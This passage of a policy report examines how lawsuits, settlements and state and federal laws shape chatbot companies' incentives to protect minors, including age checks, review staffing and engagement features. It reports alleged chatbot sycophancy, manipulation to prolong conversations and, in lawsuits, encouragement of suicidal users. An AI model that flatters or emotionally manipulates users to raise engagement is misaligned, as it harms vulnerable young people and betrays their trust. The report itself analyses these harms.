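Checking everyone's documents would catch more minors, but every adult would have to show documents too. If 5% of the 900 million adults gave up at that step, the company would lose 45 million users, compared with 13.5 million under the strictest policy in the table. This helps explain why OpenAI and Character.AI estimate ages first and ask only the people they flag for proof. During its tests, Common Sense Media never had to verify an age to open an account.

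### Paying people to read dangerous conversations

Software can flag a conversation, but it often takes a person to tell whether a teenager is in danger or is writing a short story. Little is publicly known about how many people do this work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

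A calculation with mostly invented numbers can illustrate what adequate staffing would cost. Suppose that each week, one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 100 million underage users has a conversation that a person should read, and that each takes ten minutes to read. Reading all 100,000 conversations would take about 16,700 hours a week. If a reviewer can read for 30 hours a week and costs $80,000 a year, OpenAI would need about 560 reviewers, at $44 million a year. If the software flagged five conversations for every one that mattered, reviewing them would cost about $220 million a year, or 0.4% of the company's revenue.

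Under the same assumptions, Character.AI would need 56 reviewers for two million minors, at $4.4 million a year, or about 7% of its revenue at the August 2026 rate. That is a heavy cost for a company already losing money, and OpenAI could afford this kind of protection far more easily. Character.AI's actual cost could be higher, because minors on a companion app probably have more such conversations than those using ChatGPT for homework.

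Besides the expense, human review means that people read very private messages, most of them from teenagers who aren't in danger. Some teenagers would stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew this. Reading distressing conversations for 30 hours a week is also hard on the reviewers. Faster intervention is possible, at least in smaller products. When Common Sense Media tested mental-health apps designed for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

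## Can lawsuits make unsafe design unprofitable?

When a company tests for longer or pays people to review dangerous conversations, it bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to users and their families. If injured users can sue and win, the company has to count some of their losses as its own. The American judge Learned Hand turned this idea into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

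B < P × L

B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Courts apply this test after an accident, but a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to apply it beforehand.

### When waiting saves the company money

Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a chatbot's launch by a month for more testing costs $50 million and prevents ten injuries worth $8 million each. The delay prevents $80 million of harm, so the company should wait. But if only half the legal claims over those injuries would succeed, waiting saves the company $40 million in damages, and launching now is $10 million cheaper. Waiting saves the company money only if more than 62.5% of claims would succeed.

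| Version of the example | Company saves by waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim succeeds | $80 million | Wait |
| Half succeed | $40 million | Launch |
| Half succeed, and each winner also gets $4 million in punitive damages | $60 million | Wait |
| Half succeed, and each of the ten lawsuits costs $2 million to defend | $60 million | Wait |
| Six families in ten sue, and half of those win | $24 million | Launch |
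| Half succeed, and insurance pays three-quarters of the damages | $10 million | Launch |
| An arbitration clause deters half the claims, and half the rest succeed | $20 million | Launch |

Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation to punish serious misconduct. To make up fully for claims that fail or are never brought, the total award has to equal the harm divided by the chance that the company pays. For a harm of $8 million and a 50% chance, that is $16 million per successful claim. If four families in ten never sue, the chance falls to 30% and the necessary award rises to about $27 million. Punitive damages usually require proof that a company knowingly disregarded a danger, so internal documents about motive can affect how much it pays.

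The chance of detecting harm from a chatbot is probably low. Nearly two-thirds of the young Americans who asked one for mental health advice had told nobody about it, so some parents may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

The effect of insurance depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If the premium is the same however long the company tests, insurance removes most of the reason to delay a launch for more testing. If the insurer inspects the testing and charges more for a rushed launch, the company has that reason again. California doesn't let insurers cover punitive damages, so the company must pay those itself.

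Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator, usually one user at a time, which discourages claims and keeps evidence out of public view. They are less useful against families, because minors can often cancel their contracts. The clauses also don't bind a state that never accepted the terms, and companies can't always enforce them against adults. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration in an unrelated antitrust case.

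Delay and bankruptcy weaken the incentive further. If the company pays the $40 million five years later and could earn 10% a year on its money until then, the cost is only about $25 million in today's terms. A company also can't pay more than it has, and families with claims against Character.AI now have to compete with its other creditors.

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Most of the claims against chatbot companies use one of three legal theories.

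| Theory | What it means | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product is more dangerous than it should be | It flatters a distressed teenager and prolongs the conversation |
| Failure to warn | The company didn't tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about | Parents don't learn that safeguards can weaken in long chats |
| Deceptive safety claims | The company misled the public about how safe the product was | It advertises protections that are easy to get around |

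In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines bring the design and warning claims under both strict liability and negligence. A company can be strictly liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but it can defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable precautions. Hand's formula therefore applies most directly to negligence. The Raines also sue under California's unfair competition law.

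States rely more on deception claims. They generally don't have to prove that a chatbot injured a particular child, and they can often seek a penalty for each violation. A penalty of $5,000 for each of 200,000 misled users would come to $1 billion, far more than the damages in the example above. But a company can also reduce this risk by promising less, without making the product safer.

### The cases against OpenAI

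In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. He paused the cases, which form Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, until a trial judge could be assigned. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, explains in its *Case Update* that the families had filed in several counties, including Los Angeles and Alameda, and that the court found common questions of law and fact.

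Coordination lets one court handle shared questions before trial, such as which documents OpenAI must hand over. This makes the claims cheaper to pursue, because lawyers for many families can use the same evidence, but it doesn't mean the claims are sound.

The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated suits at 33 on 1 December. One of the newest suits involves Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His father alleges that months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT led to his death, and that OpenAI designed the product to maximise engagement. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), Mathias had no history of mental illness, and police found no family or emotional cause. In Adam Raine's case, by contrast, OpenAI points to suicidal thoughts that began before he used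 ChatGPT. The account of Mathias's history comes from his family's lawyers, and no court has tested it.

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). It also seeks to hold Altman personally liable, and the Florida Attorney General alleges that he "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment" of ChatGPT as used in the state. A personal judgment could influence a chief executive more than one paid by shareholders, unless the company or its insurer covered it.

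Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints, which the states filed separately through the same lawyers. Including Florida's case, similar claims are now before nine state courts, which could rule differently.

The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, including by rating its app suitable for ages 12 or 13 and over. They also say it released successive models without enough testing and collected children's data without proper consent. They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to raise engagement and make them dependent. The best public evidence for the engagement claim is the April 2025 update, which OpenAI reportedly chose partly because users came back to it more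 often. But OpenAI withdrew that version within days, so the states would need evidence about other versions to show a lasting practice.

The Raines' complaint lacks internal messages about motive, but a separate investigation may produce them. In June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. According to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, the subpoena demands records on how the company keeps users engaged, how ChatGPT treats minors, and sycophancy. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026), a spokesperson says that OpenAI is cooperating and takes the states' concerns seriously.

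### Character.AI's settlements

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Sewell Setzer's mother and several other families on undisclosed terms. Settling gives a family money without years of litigation and spares the companies a trial. It also makes the case less useful as a warning, because rivals can't see how much the companies paid and the public doesn't see the evidence.

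The company still faced a suit from Kentucky, filed the same month as the settlements. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot, and reports that some chatbot companies have begun changing their policies to prepare for investigations. If so, the lawsuits are already affecting companies that haven't been sued.

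### Section 230 and free speech

Internet companies have long defended themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects a service from liability for content that someone else supplies. A forum, for example, isn't normally liable for a member's dangerous post. This defence is weaker for chatbot companies because their own models generate the replies. According to Daily Journal, it doesn't apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases, and Stan reports that courts have rejected it for chatbots. A company whose users write the chatbot characters might still argue that those users supplied some of the harmful content.

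The main ruling on free speech comes from the Setzer case. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output and the public's right to receive it. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that this output is speech, according to Daily Journal. She let the product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, its two founders and Google, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reports.

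At that early stage, a judge asks whether the plaintiff would have a case if the alleged facts were true. Conway therefore didn't find that the chatbot was defective or that it caused Setzer's death, and she left open whether its output counts as speech. Her decision doesn't bind the California courts hearing the claims against OpenAI.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives both sides of the wider argument. One side says people should be free to create works without fearing that a jury will hold them liable when a tiny fraction of the audience behaves harmfully. On the other side, law professor Mary Anne Franks points out that the Constitution doesn't protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. A court could accept her point and still protect most of what a chatbot writes. A claim about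 notifications or relationship levels may be easier to win than one about a chatbot's reply, because it depends less on what the chatbot wrote.

OpenAI is also relying on a free speech defence in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University. A widow was still arguing against that defence in October 2026, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

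### What social media companies have had to pay

Cases against social networks are further along and give some idea of the possible costs. Rossini (2026) explains in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that the states avoided Section 230 by suing Meta over its product design and safety claims instead of what users posted. A Los Angeles jury accepted a similar argument in an individual's lawsuit, finding that Meta and Google had negligently designed products that contributed to a girl's mental health problems.

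The table compares the amounts with Meta's profit of about $60 billion in 2025.

| Case | Amount for Meta | Time Meta takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | $4.2 million | 37 minutes |
| New Mexico judgments | Over $900 million | 5 to 6 days |
| Settlement with 47 states and others | Up to $17.1 billion | 3 to 4 months |
| Separate Texas settlement | Over $1 billion | 6 days |

Google's share of the Los Angeles verdict was $1.8 million. Meta is appealing that verdict and challenging the New Mexico judgments. The verdict is tiny for a company of Meta's size, but thousands of similar claims are pending, and a thousand such awards would cost Meta $4.2 billion.

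Meta reached the large settlement on 26 August 2026, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, California. It denied wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the total, including Texas, at roughly $18 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that $12.7 billion of this is guaranteed. Meta owes the other $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable limits and pay matching shares.

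Spread over ten years, $18 billion is $1.8 billion a year, or about 3% of Meta's 2025 profit. Investors seemed relieved. Meta's shares rose 2.3% after the announcement, according to Techopedia, which cites Reuters.

But whether unsafe design is still profitable depends on how much the disputed features earned from minors, not on total profit. If they added $1 billion a year, a payment of $1.8 billion a year would make them a bad investment. If they added $5 billion, they would still be profitable. The actual figure isn't public. Because the guaranteed payments cover past conduct, Meta owes them no matter how much teenagers use its apps in future. Its future income from minors depends more on the new design rules and the threat of another lawsuit than on these payments.

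$1.8 billion a year would be almost 4% of OpenAI's revenue at its current rate, compared with roughly 1% of Meta's. OpenAI is also losing money, so the threat of a similar settlement should influence it more.

### The design changes at Meta

The settlement with Meta limits how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram unless a parent lifts the restrictions. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the current terms and stricter ones that depend on Meta's rivals.

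| Default for under-18s | Now | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

The daily limit applies across both apps and across multiple accounts. Meta must also mute most notifications overnight and during school hours, hide like counts by default, prompt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling and offer them a feed that isn't personalised. Within a year, it must be able to distinguish children, teenagers and adults to a set standard of accuracy. According to PPC Land, the court has entered the agreement as a judgment, so the deadlines are now running.

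Unlike a fine, these terms reduce engagement directly. They also go further than the break reminders in ChatGPT's teen version, which a teenager can dismiss. But *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King of Stanford as saying that infinite scroll remains. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff, though the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. The audits last five years, as do the time limit and overnight block unless rivals join.

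The terms that depend on rivals address part of the problem in the race model described earlier. If Meta alone limits teenagers to an hour, they may spend the rest of the evening on TikTok, so Meta has more reason to accept a strict rule when its competitors do too. The settlement also covers new competitors, defined as similar apps with at least five million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on them. A companion app may not be similar enough to count, and teenagers could spend some of the time they used to spend on Instagram there instead.

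It took the states about five years to get these changes from Meta. They began investigating in 2021 and sued in 2023. A 13-year-old who was using Instagram when the investigation began was an adult by the time the changes were won. King expects AI developers to have less time than that to prepare.

### The companies' defence

Causation is the hardest thing for a family to prove. Civil plaintiffs usually have to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injury affects 10 in 100,000 teenagers who don't use chatbots and 15 in 100,000 who do, and that chatbots cause the difference. Chatbots cause a third of the injuries among users, but each family can show only a one-in-three chance that a chatbot caused theirs. On statistics alone, every family would lose and the companies would pay nothing for real harm. If the rate among users rose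 to 25 in 100,000, the chance would be 60% and every family could win, including those whose child would have been injured anyway.

Transcripts can make a plaintiff's case stronger than the statistics alone suggest, for example by showing that a chatbot encouraged a plan the user hadn't raised. They can also help the company, and OpenAI says the transcripts of Adam Raine's chats help its defense.

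Companies also argue that users broke the rules, as OpenAI does in the Raine case, but a company can still be liable for misuse it could have foreseen. This defence may work better for reducing an award than for avoiding liability, since juries can often assign part of the fault to the user. It is less persuasive when the user is a child.

OpenAI made a related defence in the Florida State University case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known if its own software had repeatedly flagged a user as being in danger.

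The companies' best policy argument is that broad liability could remove useful help. Suppose a chatbot's answers about mental health are worth $1,000 to each of 10,000 teenagers but also cause an injury that does $8 million of harm. The total benefit is $10 million, which exceeds the harm. But if the company earns only $1 million from the answers and has to pay for the injury, it loses $7 million and will stop answering those questions. Teenagers who can't get other care would lose the most.

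This is a good argument against making companies pay for every injury, but a weaker one against negligence claims. A company that has taken every precaution worth its cost isn't negligent under Hand's formula, so its chatbot could keep answering. But the company needs to know in advance what a court will consider reasonable, and courts have given little guidance so far.

### What remains undecided

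No jury has yet decided whether a chatbot caused a young user's death, or whether training one for engagement makes it defective. California's courts haven't settled whether ChatGPT is a product, to which strict liability applies, or a service, to which it generally doesn't. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech, whether a company must alert someone when a user seems to be in danger, and whether a chief executive can be personally liable for a model's design. A company doing the calculation at the start of this section therefore has to guess how many claims would succeed and what each would cost.

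## Which laws restrict engagement features for minors?

A statute can set rules before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit makes a company pay afterward. A statute can also cover every competitor, so a company that protects minors loses fewer young users to rivals that don't.

California's first chatbot law was SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Colorado followed with HB 1263 (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). California then passed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). Two U.S. Senate bills go further in some respects: the *Youth AI Privacy Act*, in a substitute text proposed by Senator Edward Markey, and the *SAFE KIDS Act*, by Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff.

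| Text | Status | Main limit on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Signed 13 October 2025 | Reminders to take a break |
| HB 1263, Colorado | Signed 29 May 2026, duties start 1 January 2027 | No unpredictable rewards |
| SB 1119, California | Signed 10 September 2026 | Time limits, notifications off by default |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) | Federal bill | No rewards, notifications or advertising |
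| SAFE KIDS Act | Federal bill | No replies that discourage breaks |

### Bans on particular features

HB 1263 bars companies from giving minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals with the intent to encourage increased engagement". Like a slot machine, such rewards give users a reason to keep coming back, because any visit might bring one.

Colorado's statute covers only rewards given at unpredictable intervals, which leaves out a lot. Linky, Paradot and Replika, for example, give users currency for the first visit of each day, which is predictable. In August, the Colorado Department of Law published draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), that count leaderboards, badges and login streaks as "points or similar rewards". But the statute's limit to unpredictable intervals still applies, so a company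 could probably comply by giving rewards on a fixed schedule and keep most of the feature's benefit.

Intent is also hard to prove. Under the draft, the state may consider whether a reward lengthens a minor's sessions or brings them back more often. The state could then use a company's own A/B tests as evidence against it.

Markey's bill has neither condition and bans "any reward or incentive based on the frequency of use, time spent" or activity. It also covers several features that Colorado doesn't.

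| Feature | Colorado's HB 1263 | Youth AI Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards for use | Banned if meant to raise engagement | Banned |
| Fixed daily rewards | Probably allowed | Banned |
| Push notifications | No specific rule | Banned, apart from notices that the chatbot is AI |
| Messages the user didn't prompt | No specific rule | Banned |
| Typing bubbles and "online" signs | No specific rule | Banned |
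| Memory of earlier chats | Minor can control it | Ends after 12 hours without use, or after three days |

California relies more on defaults. Under Adam's Law, notifications start switched off for minors and only a parent can change that, according to a California Senate press release from Steve Padilla, who wrote the law. The law also limits how long minors can use a chatbot. A time limit costs little for a company that charges a flat fee, because it spends less on computing when users send fewer messages. Switching off notifications matters more to an app like HiWaifu, which shows an advertisement whenever someone opens a chat.

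SB 243 is much less strict. It requires a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is AI and that the user should take a break. A typical session on Chai lasts 90 minutes, so most users would never see one. An early version of the bill also targeted unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed this provision before passing it. The SAFE KIDS Act would require a notice every 30 minutes that the chatbot is AI.

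Rules about what a chatbot says are harder to write than rules about features such as badges. Colorado requires reasonable measures against replies that simulate emotional dependence, and the draft rules mention "expressions of loneliness, abandonment, guilt, or emotional distress" used to prolong a chat. That covers a companion that pleads with the user to stay, but it doesn't clearly cover hinting that there is one more thing to tell, which works through curiosity and was the most effective tactic in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. The SAFE KIDS Act comes closer, with a ban on "any output designed to discourage taking breaks".

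In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that require companion services to offer an easy way to exit and to stop when the user asks to leave. A regulator can test compliance by saying goodbye 200 times, as the researchers did, without having to decide which emotion each reply appeals to.

### Limits on advertising and the use of minors' data

Markey's bill would bar a company from setting up its chatbot to advertise to a user it knows is a minor. It would also bar product recommendations influenced by a payment from the seller.

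In the earlier invented example, a message cost half a cent to answer and earned 0.6 cents from advertising, for a profit of 0.1 cents. A ban on advertising to minors would turn that profit into a loss of half a cent, so the company would no longer gain when a teenager with a free account kept chatting. The ban would change little for ChatGPT, because OpenAI already keeps advertising away from teenagers. It would matter more for companion apps that depend on advertising.

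The bill's limit on training could have a larger effect. A company couldn't use a minor's personal data to train a model, except to find or fix risks of harm. Chai's 2023 method trained a model on when each user stopped writing, and a company using it would have to leave out the conversations of users it knew were minors. But the company could still use adults' conversations to train a chatbot to hold attention, then offer that chatbot to minors.

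Neither limit affects subscriptions, so a company would still profit if a child's daily use kept a parent paying. The SAFE KIDS Act would bar a chatbot from asking a child for gifts or in-app purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

The European Union's ban on profile-based advertising to minors, mentioned earlier, is narrower than Markey's, since it permits advertising that doesn't use a profile.

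### Duties to find out who is a minor

All these protections apply only when the company knows, or must assume, that a user is under 18. If a rule covers only known minors, companies have an incentive not to find out users' ages.

Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable methods or generally accepted methods". Under the draft rules, a company can't treat an inconclusive result as a sign that a user is an adult. It also can't deliberately ignore certain evidence, including a user's statement that they are a minor and repeated talk about high school. If OpenAI left an account in the adult version after the user said they were 13, as happened in Common Sense Media's test, that could count against the company under these rules.

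The two federal bills take opposite positions on age checks. Markey's bill covers cases where a company should have known a user's age from the circumstances, but it doesn't require the company to check. The SAFE KIDS Act would make a company "treat any user as a child" until it has verified that the user is an adult. A company that didn't check would then lose money because its adult customers would be limited to the children's version. It would also lose revenue from adults who leave rather than prove their age.

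Adam's Law makes chatbot companies use the age-bracket signal required by a 2025 California law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Age Attestation on Computing Devices* (2026) describes a similar law, under which the person setting up a device gives the user's age or birth date. This means each chatbot company doesn't have to collect documents. The signal works less well when a child uses a parent's old phone, so Colorado's draft forbids companies to ignore other evidence that contradicts it.

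Australia bases its age-check requirements on a chatbot's risk. Under industry codes that took effect in March 2026, companion chatbots that can have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm must keep minors away from that material. A company can avoid the expense of checking ages by making its chatbot safe for everyone, an option the SAFE KIDS Act doesn't offer.

### Duties to test and report

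Padilla's summary of Adam's Law includes mandatory risk assessments "before the release of a new or substantially modified companion chatbot". If every company has to do these assessments, none can release a month earlier by skipping them. Staff who want more time can also tell managers that launching without an assessment would be illegal, which is a stronger argument than saying that a model feels slightly off.

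A lot depends on what counts as a substantial modification. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users kept the name GPT-4o, so OpenAI could plausibly have called it routine. The SAFE KIDS Act has the same weakness, since it would require an assessment before any update with a "materially different feature or version". Requiring an assessment also doesn't set a minimum score, so it wouldn't by itself have stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.1 Instant, which scored lower than its predecessor on two mental-health tests.

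Colorado requires annual reports instead, starting in July 2027. By itself, a count of how often a chatbot referred people to a crisis line means little, because a high number could come from a careful product or from a large one. The draft rules therefore require the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that involved a real risk. Companies would also have to report how many users they had wrongly classed as adults or as minors, a figure that outsiders have so far had to piece together from leaks and small tests. (The draft has an obvious slip: the first report is due by 1 July 2027 but has to cover all of 2027.)

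None of these reporting duties clearly requires a company to reveal its engagement targets. For example, OpenAI could tell a regulator how often ChatGPT gave out a helpline number without disclosing that its managers wanted 5% more daily users.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to assess the risks to children before making a significant change to their design. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users see each other's posts, so the version passed in 2023 leaves out some chatbots that talk to one person at a time.

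### A general duty of care

The SAFE KIDS Act requires a company to take measures that "reasonably mitigate any child safety risk" before offering a chatbot to children. The harms covered include suicide, sexual exploitation, and severe psychological harm such as depression or an eating disorder. A general duty like this makes the company responsible for foreseeable harm however it arises, so it also applies to new features that a list of banned features would miss.

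This is close to Learned Hand's test for negligence, but it applies before anyone is hurt. A company would have to consider a relationship score or an affectionate goodbye even if no statute mentioned it. But "reasonably" has no settled meaning for chatbots, and a cautious company might exclude minors.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable of" encouraging self-harm, among other things. Newsom was concerned that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors, according to a California Legislature analysis. His concern was sound, because any language model might produce a terrible reply once in a million conversations, so almost none could meet that standard. A duty to take reasonable precautions is easier to meet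 because a rare failure doesn't automatically violate it.

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A violation is harder to prove than under the SAFE KIDS Act, because a regulator has to show exploitation as well as a risk.

### What breaking a rule would cost

The Colorado House's April version of HB 1263, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), set a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counted each unlawful reply as a separate violation. The penalty for one reply would equal a year's revenue from about 300 of Chai's daily users. The Senate later amended the bill.

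The state also has to find the violation. If it detected one unlawful reply in a thousand, the expected penalty would be $5 per reply, still far more than a company earns from a message. If it detected one in a million, the expected penalty would be half a cent, about what the reply costs to generate in the earlier examples. In the final fiscal note, *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements* (2026), Colorado Legislative Council Staff project no new spending or staff and say the Department of Law can collect and publish the reports within its existing budget. Colorado may therefore depend heavily on complaints, journalists and outside testers to find violations.

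Markey's bill would also let parents sue and seek punitive damages, so enforcement wouldn't depend on a government office having time.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and how they enforce age limits.

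Most of the evidence about motive lacks these records. A company's answer could show how much revenue an extra minute of use brings in, or whether the company tracks minors' use separately. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry doesn't itself change what a company may do. Such studies are also slow. The agency ordered social media and video companies to provide similar information in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024, a period in which a chatbot company could replace its main model many times.

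Both federal bills give the FTC a role, and Markey's would let it treat a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice.

### Could federal law override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 calling for a national AI standard that would override conflicting state laws, except those protecting child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so overriding one would require an act of Congress or a court ruling.

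The exemption might not cover all of HB 1263, which also requires companies to tell adults that they are talking to AI. A company could argue that this requirement isn't a child-safety rule. Markey's bill, by contrast, leaves in force any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as it does. It would set a national minimum, and companies would still have to follow stricter state laws.

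### Objections to these laws

Companies complain that terms such as "engagement" and "emotional dependence" are too vague to guide product design. The industry group NetChoice, in *Comments for the Record on Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026), asked Colorado for objective safety criteria. FPF (2026), a privacy think-tank, wanted a clearer exemption for chatbots limited to a "narrow and discrete topic". Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made a related objection to a separate California law on social media, arguing that the law's definition of "addictive features" was so broad that it would amount to a ban for under-16s.

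Engagement can be defined, since companies measure it every day, but it is hard to restrict because a good maths tutor also increases return visits. Colorado's law partly avoids this problem by restricting a type of reward instead of engagement itself. Markey's less careful bill would ban "any form of solicitation of engagement from a user", which on a broad reading could include asking a distressed teenager whether they are safe.

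The privacy objection is stronger, because a company has to estimate everyone's age to protect some users as minors. Colorado's draft reduces the privacy risk. Companies may collect only the data they need, should delete it promptly, and can't make a government ID the only option. But the draft also has a rule that companies keep reassessing users' ages from their conversations and behaviour, and following it well means analysing adults' private chats more closely. Device signals reduce the need for documents but not for this monitoring.

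Bans can also remove useful features. Under Markey's bill, a pupil couldn't get a revision reminder, and a teenager with a nut allergy would have to mention it again at least every three days unless a parent had extended the chatbot's memory. The memory limit could even weaken protection. Adam Raine's messages grew more worrying over months, and OpenAI has since trained ChatGPT to consider earlier warning signs. The bill lets companies process a minor's messages to address identified risks, but its rule on personalising replies has no such exception. Colorado's draft, by contrast, asks companies how they detect risks that build up over repeated conversations. A better federal bill would exempt danger signs from the memory limit but still apply it to the details a chatbot uses to seem like a friend.

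Protective defaults that parents can change are a reasonable compromise for reminders. Few parents adjust such settings, so most minors would keep the defaults, but families that wanted notifications could turn them on.

Small companies also complain that compliance costs fall disproportionately on startups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The earlier estimate of staffing costs supports this complaint, since reviewing dangerous chats would take a far larger share of Character.AI's revenue than of OpenAI's. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". OpenAI may simply agree with the law, but it can also afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals.

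Under Colorado's draft, the standard for a company's age checks depends on its size and resources, and a company can use a report written for another state if it is similar enough to the one Colorado requires. A full exemption for small firms would be a mistake because companion apps often come from small firms, and companion apps handled simulated adolescent crises much worse than general assistants did.

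Murray reports in the Denver Post that some advocates thought the final version of HB 1263 didn't go far enough.

### Has a rule changed a product yet?

The best example predates all these laws. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no age check. Luka added one in response. In 2025, the authority fined the company €5 million and found that the new check was inadequate.

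The American evidence is weaker. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors 16 days after Newsom signed SB 243, but it was also facing lawsuits, and SB 243 didn't require a ban. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens while Adam's Law was before the legislature. It had introduced break reminders in August 2025, before SB 243 became law, so SB 243's reminder requirement partly matched what the largest company was already doing.

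Colorado's law will allow a cleaner test from 1 January 2027. Researchers could repeat the audit by Rauh and colleagues using accounts registered to minors in Colorado and in a state without such a law. If random rewards disappear only from the Colorado accounts, the law is the likely reason. Companies that replace them with fixed daily rewards will be using a gap in the law's wording.
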